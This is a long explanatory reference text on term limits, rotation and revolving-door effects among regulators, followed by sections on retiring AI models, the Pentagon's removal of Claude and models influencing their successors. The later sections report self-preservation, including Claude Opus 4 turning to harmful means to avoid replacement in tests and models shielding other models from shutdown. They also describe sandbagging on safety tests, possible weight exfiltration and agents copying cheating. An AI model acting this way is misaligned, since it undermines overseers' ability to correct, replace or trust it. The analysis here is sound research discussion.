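Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini studied a commercial bank that regularly reassigned its loan officers to different borrowers. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2010), they report that officers who expected to hand over a borrower soon wrote more accurate reports, with more bad news about the borrower's chances of repaying. Their careers suffered less when they reported bad news themselves than when a successor exposed it.

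The bank benefited before the new officer arrived. A new audit firm, by contrast, looks at different risks only once it takes over. The effect probably depends on how easily a successor can discover what went wrong. Missed loan payments are hard to overlook, but a new customs officer may never learn what a predecessor let through.

### Inspectors at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. These *resident inspectors* live near the plant and check its work day to day, so they may become too friendly with its staff. The NRC planned to move them at least every five years to keep them objective. GAO, Congress's audit office, objected to the plan in its 1983 report *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*. Government allowances did not cover the full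 cost of moving, so a move would leave inspectors an average of $7,700 out of pocket. The NRC had not yet enforced the rule because it feared that many inspectors would resign.

The five-year limit later took effect, and the NRC (1997) concluded that it seemed to have helped inspectors stay objective. Even so, the agency was preparing to try a seven-year limit, to balance objectivity against experience. In September 2025 it raised the limit from seven years to ten because the posts were hard to fill (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, agreed that having to move every seven years made it harder to recruit and keep inspectors.

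Under the term-length formula at the start of this reference, the best term would double from five years to ten if replacing an inspector had become four times as costly, or if capture grew a quarter as fast as the NRC once thought. Safford's memo gives no evidence for either. It requires a review of how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not of how it affects objectivity.

The NRC has other safeguards. Its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism", so an inspector who resents a plant isn't objective either. Resident inspectors must spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. Supervisors normally watch them at work at least once a year, and assess the inspectors' objectivity in annual reviews. Senior officials also ask the plant's managers for feedback, which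 could hurt a strict inspector, although the officials must check whether any complaint is valid.

These safeguards need enough staff to work well. In 2025 the NRC missed its target for giving resident inspectors experience at other sites and blamed that year's government shutdown. Seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) also investigated inconsistent guidance on inspectors' postings and objectivity.

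### Handing over what an official knows

A new inspector can read the plant's records but will not know which pump tends to fail or which manager plays down problems. NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), which covers plants that process nuclear fuel, recommends that the old and new inspectors overlap for about three months to pass on some of this knowledge. It also says that inspectors should not normally move within four years of arriving or return to the same plant later. A promotion at the same plant does not restart the ten-year count.

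International development organisations face a similar problem, because their projects depend on staff who know the local ministries and contractors. Heinzel and Tobin found in *Managing Turnover* that 45 of the 54 main organisations mention rotation or mobility policies in public documents. World Bank staff stay in an assignment for at least three years and look for another by the fifth year. After seven years, their managers help arrange a move.

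Earlier research linked changes of project leader to weaker results. Heinzel and Tobin think the damage depends on how the change happens. In a previous study, they found that unexpected departures were associated with worse purchasing practices and more complaints to the Bank's Inspection Panel. This is consistent with planning reducing the damage, but leaders may also be more likely to quit projects that are already failing.

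They also expect a handover to do less harm if it is well organised and the successor has worked in similar countries. They plan to test this by asking Bank staff to judge imaginary projects, which will show what experienced people believe but not what happens to real projects.

Scheduled rotation at least makes a proper handover possible, because everyone knows the date in advance. The NRC admits that it often cannot arrange a long overlap when an inspector leaves suddenly. Planning also has to cover practical details. Customs in El Salvador rotated staff without making sure that everyone had the access they needed, which caused widespread delays. A corrupt officer can also use an overlap to introduce the successor to the people who pay bribes. A supervisor could reduce that risk by making the introductions instead.

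### Why real rotation falls short of the laboratory results

Abbink rotated partners every round, while a government might move an official every five years. An importer who sees the same customs officer once a month would deal with that officer sixty times in a five-year posting. In the first example, the officer had a reason to deliver a favour as long as the expected number of later deals was at least 4/3. If people trust each other as Abbink's fixed pairs did, a five-year limit might disrupt only the last few of the sixty deals. Randomly assigning each shipment to an officer is much closer to what Abbink tested.

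His players also could not recognise one another, hire a broker or pay for a better post. Those restrictions let him isolate the effect of changing partners, but they ruled out most of the ways rotation has failed in customs services. His game also left out the expense of training and the loss of experience. Some police officers in Namibia thought rotation worked against corruption, but the force rarely used it because it was too expensive.

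Field studies may also miss real benefits. An experimenter can count every bribe, but researchers in the field have to rely on tax revenue, opinions or the number of officials punished, and rotation could reduce bribery without changing any of these measures. Rotation could also look more effective than it is because, as Abbink points out, governments tend to act against bribery after a scandal, when officials are already being more careful. The field evidence is too weak to show that rotation fails in general, but it gives governments little reason to expect that moving staff every few years will bring the large reductions seen in the laboratory.

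## Regulators who leave for the industry they regulated

A rotated customs officer always has another post to go to, but an official whose term ends needs a new employer, and the firms with most use for that official are often the ones the official regulated. A limit on tenure can therefore give officials a motive to favour the industry they regulate that a lifelong career would not.

If an agency has 100 inspectors who each stay for 30 years, about seven are in their last two years at any time, and most of those will retire. If inspectors must leave after six years, about 33 are in their last two years, and nearly all of them will need another job. Ambition for another post seems to restrain some mayors in their final term, but mayors have to win over voters or a party, while an inspector may have to win over the firm they inspect.

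*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can report. The prospect of an industry job can influence a regulator without one, because the regulator can see whom the industry has hired before and how those people behaved. Ordinary anti-corruption measures therefore have little to detect.

### Going easy or showing off

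There are two main hypotheses about how the revolving door affects officials before they leave. Under the *capture hypothesis*, they are lenient with firms that might hire them. Under the *skill hypothesis*, they enforce the rules strictly, because employers want people who know the rules and can win difficult cases. Which effect occurs depends on what employers want, since a firm that hires a former official for their good relations with the agency has little use for someone who is disliked there.

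The skill hypothesis is not entirely reassuring. Officials might also favour complicated rules, since firms would then need to hire someone who understands them.

Both are hard to test because researchers usually learn about a move only after it happens. An official who treated a firm leniently and later joined it may have wanted the job, or may have admired the firm all along.

### Patent examiners

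American patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Inventors mostly apply through law firms, which like to hire former examiners and pay them much more than the patent office does. The office assigns applications roughly at random to the examiners in each narrow technical field, so examiners cannot pick easy cases from a firm they like. A supervisor has to approve each decision but rarely looks closely.

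Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million patent decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners who left granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to their future employers than to other firms, a difference of 8.5–11.9 percentage points. The lower estimate comes from comparing decisions by the same examiner and adjusting for each firm's overall success rate, so it can't be explained by some examiners being more lenient or some firms winning patents more often.

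An examiner's fondness for one particular firm still could. Three further results make that less likely:

- Examiners who left also favoured other firms in the same postcode area as the one that hired them, granting those firms 6.2–11% more patents. They presumably wanted to work in that area and did not know which firm would have a vacancy.
- The advantage for future employers averaged about 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak years, when a good impression was less likely to lead to a job.
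- Leavers were more generous to firms near the universities they had attended, where they were also more likely to find work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.

The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21–27% less often, which suggests that the examiners held these firms to a lower standard. This is the best evidence for the capture hypothesis, although it concerns junior staff who decide alone and whose supervisors have little time to check their work.

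### Lawyers at the financial regulator

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sues companies that publish false accounts. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 such cases between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers judged each lawyer's toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the chief executive personally. They could not use the share of cases won, because 93% ended in a settlement.

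Lawyers who left for law firms in general won larger damages when a case included any, but did not clearly differ on the other two measures. The results were clearest for firms that often defend companies against the SEC. Compared with leaving for a firm that did a middling amount of this work, leaving for one in the top quarter was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher chance of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher chance of a charge against the chief executive. This favours the skill hypothesis, but specialist firms may also hire the best lawyers, who would have been tough wherever they hoped to work next.

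However, SEC staff who later joined the specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if their next firm already employed many former SEC staff. In those settings, contacts may have mattered more than a reputation for toughness.

The study could examine only cases the SEC had filed, which is a larger gap in the evidence. A lawyer who wanted to help a company could do far more by not suing it, and the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigates but does not sue. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this by comparing heavily publicized cases, which would have been hard to drop, with the others, and found no difference.

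### Bank regulators

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 35,000 career histories of current and former bank regulators, collected from a professional networking site. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, and more people joined the regulatory agencies at those times too. Lucca and colleagues argue that fewer regulators would leave during strict enforcement if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. They take this as support for the skill hypothesis, that banks hire regulators for their knowledge, which new rules and tougher enforcement make more valuable.

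They admit that their test is somewhat naive, and the study is the weakest of the four main ones. It counts moves in each state and year without following how any individual treated any particular bank. Banks in trouble with their regulator may also need people who understand the regulator, whether those people had been strict or lenient.

### Staying just below the pay limit

For one year after they leave, senior federal officials in the United States may not advise foreign entities or contact their old agency to influence it. The restriction applies to anyone whose basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Officials who hope to move to industry therefore have a reason to keep their pay just below it.

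Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined nearly 22 million yearly pay records from 2004 to 2021. In 33 of 166 agencies, unusually many people earned just under the limit. About half of those who would otherwise have earned just above it stayed below by accepting fewer promotions and smaller rises. The most willing gave up about $6,400 a year. The size of the effect is uncertain, since Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a summary of a talk on an earlier version of the paper, put it at 32% of staff in 13 agencies.

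SEC staff are a good test case because they were exempt from the restriction until 2014. Their pay clustered below the limit only after the exemption ended. Officials still in office value the option of moving to a private job, but that alone does not show whether the option makes them lenient or strict.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared SEC lawyers who earned up to $5,000 more than the limit with those who earned up to $5,000 less. The two groups had brought similar numbers of cases before 2014. Afterwards, the lawyers above the limit, for whom a private job had become less attractive, brought more cases than those below it. This supports the capture hypothesis. However, the share of these lawyers who were below the limit rose from 64% to 94%, so the few who remained above it were probably those least interested in leaving, and they may always have been keener enforcers.

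### Can both hypotheses be right?

In the patent study, patents granted by examiners who later left received 6–9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues, except when the applicant was a firm that might hire the examiner. These examiners could be very good at the job in general but unusually lenient with a few firms. An average over all of an official's cases, like the one for the SEC lawyers, can hide such favouritism.

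The employers also had different interests. A law firm that applies for patents gains from every patent an examiner grants. But firms that defend companies against the SEC gain clients when the SEC is aggressive, so they have no obvious reason to dislike a tough opponent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes research in which the revolving door looks harmful at some agencies and useful at others.

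Capture therefore seems most likely where an official decides alone, nobody checks the decision, and the next employer benefits directly from leniency. An official who argues cases in open court against a future employer's clients has more reason to impress. The two SEC studies remain hard to reconcile because one measures how hard lawyers pushed their cases and the other counts how many they brought, and a lawyer could bring fewer cases but pursue each one harder.

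### Cooling-off periods

Most American cooling-off rules allow an official to take the new job immediately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, "Revolving Door," Laws* (2012), they mainly stop former officials from lobbying or representing a private employer before the government, with stricter rules for bank examiners and procurement officials. Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they handled personally, and they may not do so for two years on matters that were only under their responsibility in their last year.

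Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. The one-year rule barred him from appearing before the SEC for the firm's clients, but POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes that he could still advise them and his new colleagues behind the scenes. Such a rule barely affects the value of a hire to an employer who wants knowledge rather than introductions.

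Earlier research on whether these rules work, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues review, is mixed:

- Restrictions on the commissioners who regulate electricity companies lowered industrial prices for a while, but had no effect on what households paid. Commissioners served shorter terms and struggled to find private jobs.
- Longer cooling-off periods for state legislators did not clearly reduce the number who became lobbyists.
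- A one-year ban that Congress imposed on its better-paid staff in 2007 reduced the share of them who became lobbyists, while demand rose for staff whom the ban did not cover.

Congressional staff also learned to avoid the ban, which applied to anyone earning at least 75% of a member's salary. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that they began keeping their pay below that threshold, much as federal officials did.

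Kalmenovitz and colleagues give a formula for how much pay an official would sacrifice to escape a restriction. As a share of salary, it is

λθτ / (r − μ)

where λ is the yearly chance of a private job offer, θ is how attractive that job is compared with the government one, and τ is the share of its value that the restriction destroys. The discount rate is r, and μ is the yearly growth in pay. With invented values of 10% for λ, 1.5 for θ, 3% for τ, 10% for r and 4% for μ, the official would give up 7.5% of salary. Doubling the length of the ban roughly doubles τ, and so doubles the sacrifice. A longer ban thus gives officials a stronger reason to stay outside its reach.

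The model also predicts how changes in the rules would affect leniency and recruitment:

| Change | Leniency | Supply of people willing to work for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year ban instead of one | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| No ban | +1.7% | +0.18% |
| Closer monitoring, which doubles the cost to an official of being lenient | −50.2% | −4.1% |

According to these figures, a cooling-off period does little harm to recruitment but also has little benefit. Monitoring is much more effective, because officials cannot avoid it by turning down a promotion. But the model assumes that leniency makes an official more attractive to private employers, which is the point in dispute. If employers reward toughness instead, a longer ban could make officials work less hard.

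The recruitment figure may also be too low for the people regulators most want. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of those who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and that the better educated left sooner. They caution in Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* that limits on moving could make it harder to attract and keep talented staff. Someone willing to take a modest salary for a few years to learn the trade may not join at all if they can't move to the industry afterwards.

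Cooling-off rules do even less about ties that officials bring with them. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest, though in a smaller sample. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee studied more distant ties between SEC staff and the companies whose filings they review. In the McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, they suggest that professional loyalties may outlast cooling-off periods of one or two years. Toynbee acknowledges in the school's *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* that a longer period would leave the SEC with fewer people to do the reviews.

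### Moves between government and AI companies

AI companies now hire former officials too. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reported on 4 August 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer. He had been a special assistant in Barack Obama's White House and then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *Anthropic任命前白宫官员应对特朗普AI监管挑战* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, adds that he had helped advance SB 53, a Californian law that makes large AI developers report their safety standards and incidents. Anthropic had publicly supported the law.

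Anthropic was then in dispute with the federal government over a Pentagon blacklisting and export controls, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were also recruiting from the Trump administration. By October 2026, Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump officials that year, one of them to its board, according to *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (财联社, 2026).

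These appointments show that AI companies want people who know how Washington works, but they are not evidence that any of these people favoured a company while in office. Cuéllar's White House job ended years before Anthropic existed. When a company hires someone who worked on a law it supported, the reason may simply be that they agree about policy.

The documented problem at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, is turnover. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). No reason was given (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*), so his resignation should not be counted as a move to industry. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing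 its research (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

The lack of published research would make any later favouritism hard to detect. Tabakovic and Wollmann could find it among patent examiners only because the patent office publishes each decision with the examiner's name. If a tester from the centre joined an AI company, outsiders would have no comparable record of how that tester had treated the company's models.

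### Which exits are safe?

The safest way for an official to leave is to retire on an adequate pension, because they then don't need another employer. This works for judges who leave at 70, but a technical regulator may want people in their thirties who know the latest methods.

Younger officials can return to a protected post, such as a permanent civil service job away from the firms they oversaw. The Cato Institute's plan to move Supreme Court justices to a lower court after 18 years uses the same idea. The post has to be good enough that officials accept it, and it needs to be guaranteed in advance, since politicians in India have used their power over transfers to control officials. Patent examiners who stayed in government did not favour firms near their old universities. This is encouraging, although many of them may never have wanted to leave.

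If neither is practical, the government can bar officials from working for the industry for a time and pay them meanwhile. The usual American rule instead lets them take the job and restricts only whom they may contact. Paying for a one-year bar after a six-year term would add about a sixth to the salary cost of the post. Officials would not need an immediate job offer, and their inside knowledge would have time to go out of date. But a one-year bar would take up less than 4% of the remaining career of someone who leaves at 38 and works until 65, and a firm can easily wait that long for a valuable recruit. None of the four main studies tested a paid bar, so its effect is a matter of judgement. It would be safer if the agency also rechecked an official's past decisions about any firm that later hired them.

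## AI models retired or removed from service so far

AI companies often replace their models, mostly for commercial reasons. Unlike an official who leaves a regulator, a retired model does not need another job, but removing it can still be difficult. Users who are fond of a model may fight to keep it, and an organisation that has built it into its systems may need months to take it out.

An AI model consists of *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its answers. The developer stores them as files and runs them on its servers. People use the model through an app such as ChatGPT, and other companies' software uses it through a programming interface (API). *Retiring* a model usually means ending this access without deleting the files. Developers retire models mainly because old ones are expensive to run. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the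 cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number.

### GPT-4o and its users

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and stopped letting ChatGPT users choose older models, including GPT-4o. Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost at once, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some came from people who had depended on a particular model for their work routines. For others, the model had been closer to a companion, and one user, whose post received 10,000 upvotes, credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return. He admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people used in their work had been a mistake.

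Rebuilding a routine after a model is retired is a *switching cost*. Someone who has spent months finding instructions that work well on one model has to test and rewrite them for the next, but a better model may soon make the effort worthwhile. Attachment is harder to overcome, because a more capable model does not replace a personality someone has grown fond of.

That attachment gave GPT-4o a constituency like a long-serving politician's. It had been ChatGPT's standard model for more than a year, so a great many people had got used to it, and enough of them complained that OpenAI changed its mind. This is a form of entrenchment, even though GPT-4o did not organise its supporters. Five days before the launch of GPT-5, about 200 people had held a funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic was retiring. ChatGPT's dissatisfied users were much harder to ignore because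 it had 700 million weekly users.

Popularity is poor evidence that a model is good for its users. In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the public reaction to GPT-4o's removal a misguided attachment to a servile, flattering personality that may reinforce people's prejudices. If he is right, that personality was a reason to remove the model, though it also made removal hard.

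OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Users who protested the first attempt had asked for more time to move their creative work and had said they liked GPT-4o's warmth. In the months between the two attempts, OpenAI responded by changing the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and adding settings that let users adjust a model's warmth and enthusiasm. The newer models won over some of GPT-4o's users by adopting part of its manner, which is a mild form of carry-over.

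Even 0.1% may be a lot of people. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 700,000, though fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day. OpenAI also influenced the figure somewhat by making GPT-5 the default, since people tend to stay with a default.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o only from ChatGPT and left the API unchanged at the time, so companies that had built products on the model could keep using it. This spared OpenAI a dispute with business customers, who would have had to test and perhaps rebuild their software to switch models.

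### Claude Opus 3 and the promise to keep weights

Anthropic published its commitments in November 2025, three months after the GPT-4o protest. It promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use when retiring it, and to record any preferences the model expressed about future models. It did not promise to act on those preferences. Anthropic gave four reasons for worrying about retirement:

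- *Safety.* In tests, some Claude models took misaligned actions, meaning actions contrary to their developer's intentions, when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
- *Users.* Some people find a particular model especially useful or appealing, even when newer ones are more capable.
- *Research.* Scientists can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- *Welfare.* Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this the most speculative reason.

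The evidence for the first reason comes from fictional scenarios. When Claude Opus 4 faced being taken offline and replaced, it argued for its continued existence, especially if the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means of preserving itself, but turned to harmful ones when the scenario left it no others. Researchers have also found that some models act to protect other models from shutdown.

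Anthropic tries to train models to respond better to such situations, but it also wants to make retirement less threatening. Dixon and Landau's proposal to give former presidents attractive roles follows the same logic, since someone who loses less by leaving has less reason to resist. This could plausibly work on a model, but Anthropic's announcement contains no evidence that models behave better once they know their weights are safe.

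Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024 and retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full process. Yet according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of the Claude app can still choose it, and others can request access through the API. Anthropic picked Opus 3 because many users and staff were fond of it and researchers found it interesting, so popularity again kept an old model in use, this time without a campaign to reverse the decision. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

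In its retirement interview, Opus 3 said it was "at peace" with its retirement and would like to keep sharing its reflections. Anthropic set up a newsletter for the model's essays, which staff review before posting. In an earlier trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users who would miss it.

These calm answers are weak evidence of safety. Anthropic itself warns that an interview's context can bias a model's responses. The tests with Opus 4 also gave the model a way to resist replacement, while in an interview it can only give its opinion.

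### Should developers keep the weights?

Häggström thinks the four reasons together make a considerable case for keeping weights, but he rejects the argument from safety. He argues that if people adopt a policy because they fear how an AI will react to the alternative, they should never have deployed that AI. A country has to deal with its ambitious politicians, but a developer can decline to release a model that resists replacement.

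A developer could agree with Häggström and still make the promise, since companies have already released models that behave this way in tests and storing the files is cheap. But that argument works only for small concessions. Anthropic is also considering whether to give past models "some concrete means of pursuing their interests". There may be good moral reasons to do that, but a company that did it out of fear would be in the position Häggström warns against.

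His second objection is that a model may turn out to be dangerous. Suppose a company finds, months after release, that a model can help people build biological weapons. Safety tests can miss such an ability, particularly if the model deliberately underperforms on them. The company would have to shut the model down quickly, and keeping the weights might be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI could copy them out of the company's systems. Häggström thinks this is likely enough that Anthropic should not have made its promise.

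A reader of his article suggested storing such a model in a high-security facility with no network connection, where researchers could study how the danger arose, and perhaps deleting it on a set date. Storing it this way would make theft much harder, though a corrupt employee might still steal the model. Deleting it would break Anthropic's promise to keep models for as long as the company exists.

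An announced exception for catastrophic danger seems a sensible compromise. It would make the promise less reassuring, because the models most capable of dangerous resistance would also be the most likely to fall under the exception. But preventing that kind of theft matters more than reassuring a model, especially since the benefit of reassurance is unproven.

### Why retirement is easy to reverse

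A retired model does not change while its weights are stored, unlike a retired judge, who ages and loses touch with the court. The developer can load the weights again and get back the same model, with the same abilities and faults. OpenAI needed only days to bring back GPT-4o, and Anthropic says that keeping weights lets it make past models available again.

Being able to restore a retired model is useful if its replacement turns out to be worse. But it also means that a retirement lasts only as long as whoever holds the weights wants it to. This is closer to rules that let a president return after a break than to a lifetime ban, except that the developer can end the break at any time.

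Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. They can later stop supporting the model but cannot recall the copies, so anyone with suitable computers can keep running it. Deleting every copy would make the retirement permanent, but once the weights are public, nobody can check that every copy is gone.

A developer can also lose control of a model without publishing it. In a lawsuit over the US military's use of Claude, Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the military's systems. The government did not rebut this evidence, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Those copies of Claude would stay in service until the military chose to remove them.

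### Orders to remove Claude from the US government

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes it as the first frontier model approved for use on classified government networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to provide it. Anthropic refused, and the government designated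 it a supply chain risk.

The district court's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* give these dates for what followed:

| Date in 2026 | Order or ruling |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
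| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which means by 1 September |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California suspends the president's order and the designation under one law, but lets the Pentagon change supplier |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a designation under a second law |
| 27 August | The California judge rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
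| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the designation under the second law |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case, which was still open in November |

Many civilian agencies acted within days of the president's order, which came in a social media post. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Some weeks later, the government had still issued no government-wide instructions for carrying out the order, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. After the first two court rulings, MeriTalk reported that agencies other than the Pentagon could work with Anthropic again, and that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except Pentagon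 work.

The Pentagon took much longer. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the move was about 90% complete, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 5 October, more than a month after the deadline, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The delay arose because several systems contained Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC story.

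### Why the courts disagreed

The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic under two laws, and each court ruled on one of them. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had illegally punished the company for publicly criticising the government. She pointed out that they had continued to negotiate with Anthropic while calling it a threat. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, "I think we are very close here."

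In Washington, two of the three judges held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering the continued use of Claude a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The third judge dissented. Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to buy its AI elsewhere, so it could continue removing Claude throughout the litigation.

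If Judge Lin is right, the case has something in common with the early retirement of judges in Hungary and Poland, where governments also used a power of removal against people who had stood in their way. A customer needs to be able to drop an AI supplier, but the threat of removal can also pressure a supplier to give up its safety rules.

While Claude was being removed from particular systems, parts of the government were adopting a newer Anthropic model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, a model Anthropic was offering for cybersecurity work.

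### Depending on one supplier

Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, Scientific American reports. The Pentagon still needed seven months to finish replacing its previous supplier.

Security checks can take up much of that time. Anthropic had spent 18 months being vetted before it was cleared for classified work, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. A new supplier that took as long to vet would have missed a six-month deadline by a year.

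Contractors had also built Claude into products they sold to the government. Trade associations told the California court that the orders had disrupted their members' work and that some members would have to re-engineer their products. Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk but, in the same order, required the company to keep providing its services for up to six months, which suggests how much the Pentagon relied on Claude. An agency that could easily do without Claude could switch it off at once, as several civilian agencies did.

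Michael told reporters that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. The Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and some with downloadable weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, described this arrangement in a television interview, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Palantir runs Maven, a military data system that had used Claude to analyse intelligence.

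Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop one, but it did not clearly get the Pentagon better terms. *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had similar limits on military use. Scientific American reports that OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then, under internal and public pressure, added protections against surveillance.

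It is also unclear how much the change disrupted the Pentagon's work. Sankar said it had no operational impact, and Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both had reasons to say the change went smoothly, since Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar's company, Palantir, benefits when customers want to switch between models.

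An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent made a less flattering comparison, saying that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed restrictions on those systems, such as the inability to build AI agents, rather than the replacement models. None of these accounts measures whether intelligence work got better or worse.

It might also take about seven months to replace a model that turned out to be unsafe. If the Pentagon had discovered a serious fault in Claude while it was the only approved model, the Pentagon would have had to either shut down the systems that relied on Claude or keep using it while engineers installed another model.

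## AI models that help to make and judge their successors

The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from other companies, but more often a developer replaces a model with its own next version. The old model may have helped to write the new one's training data, run the experiments and grade the results. Human successors such as Ecuador's Lenín Moreno broke with their patrons because they had aims of their own, but a new model may have learned its habits from the old one. In experiments, models have passed traits to other models through data that showed no sign of those traits, mostly when both had the same starting point. AI graders also tend to favour work like their own, and AI agents copy their teammates' cheating. There is much less evidence about what happens when a company replaces one commercial model with another.

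### A fondness for owls, passed on through numbers

*Distillation* means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make cheaper models that keep much of the teacher's ability. They can filter the teacher's outputs first, hoping the student will learn the teacher's skills without its faults.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that filtering may not be enough. Their main experiment had five steps:

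1. They instructed a copy of an OpenAI model to love owls. This copy was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in a strict format.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

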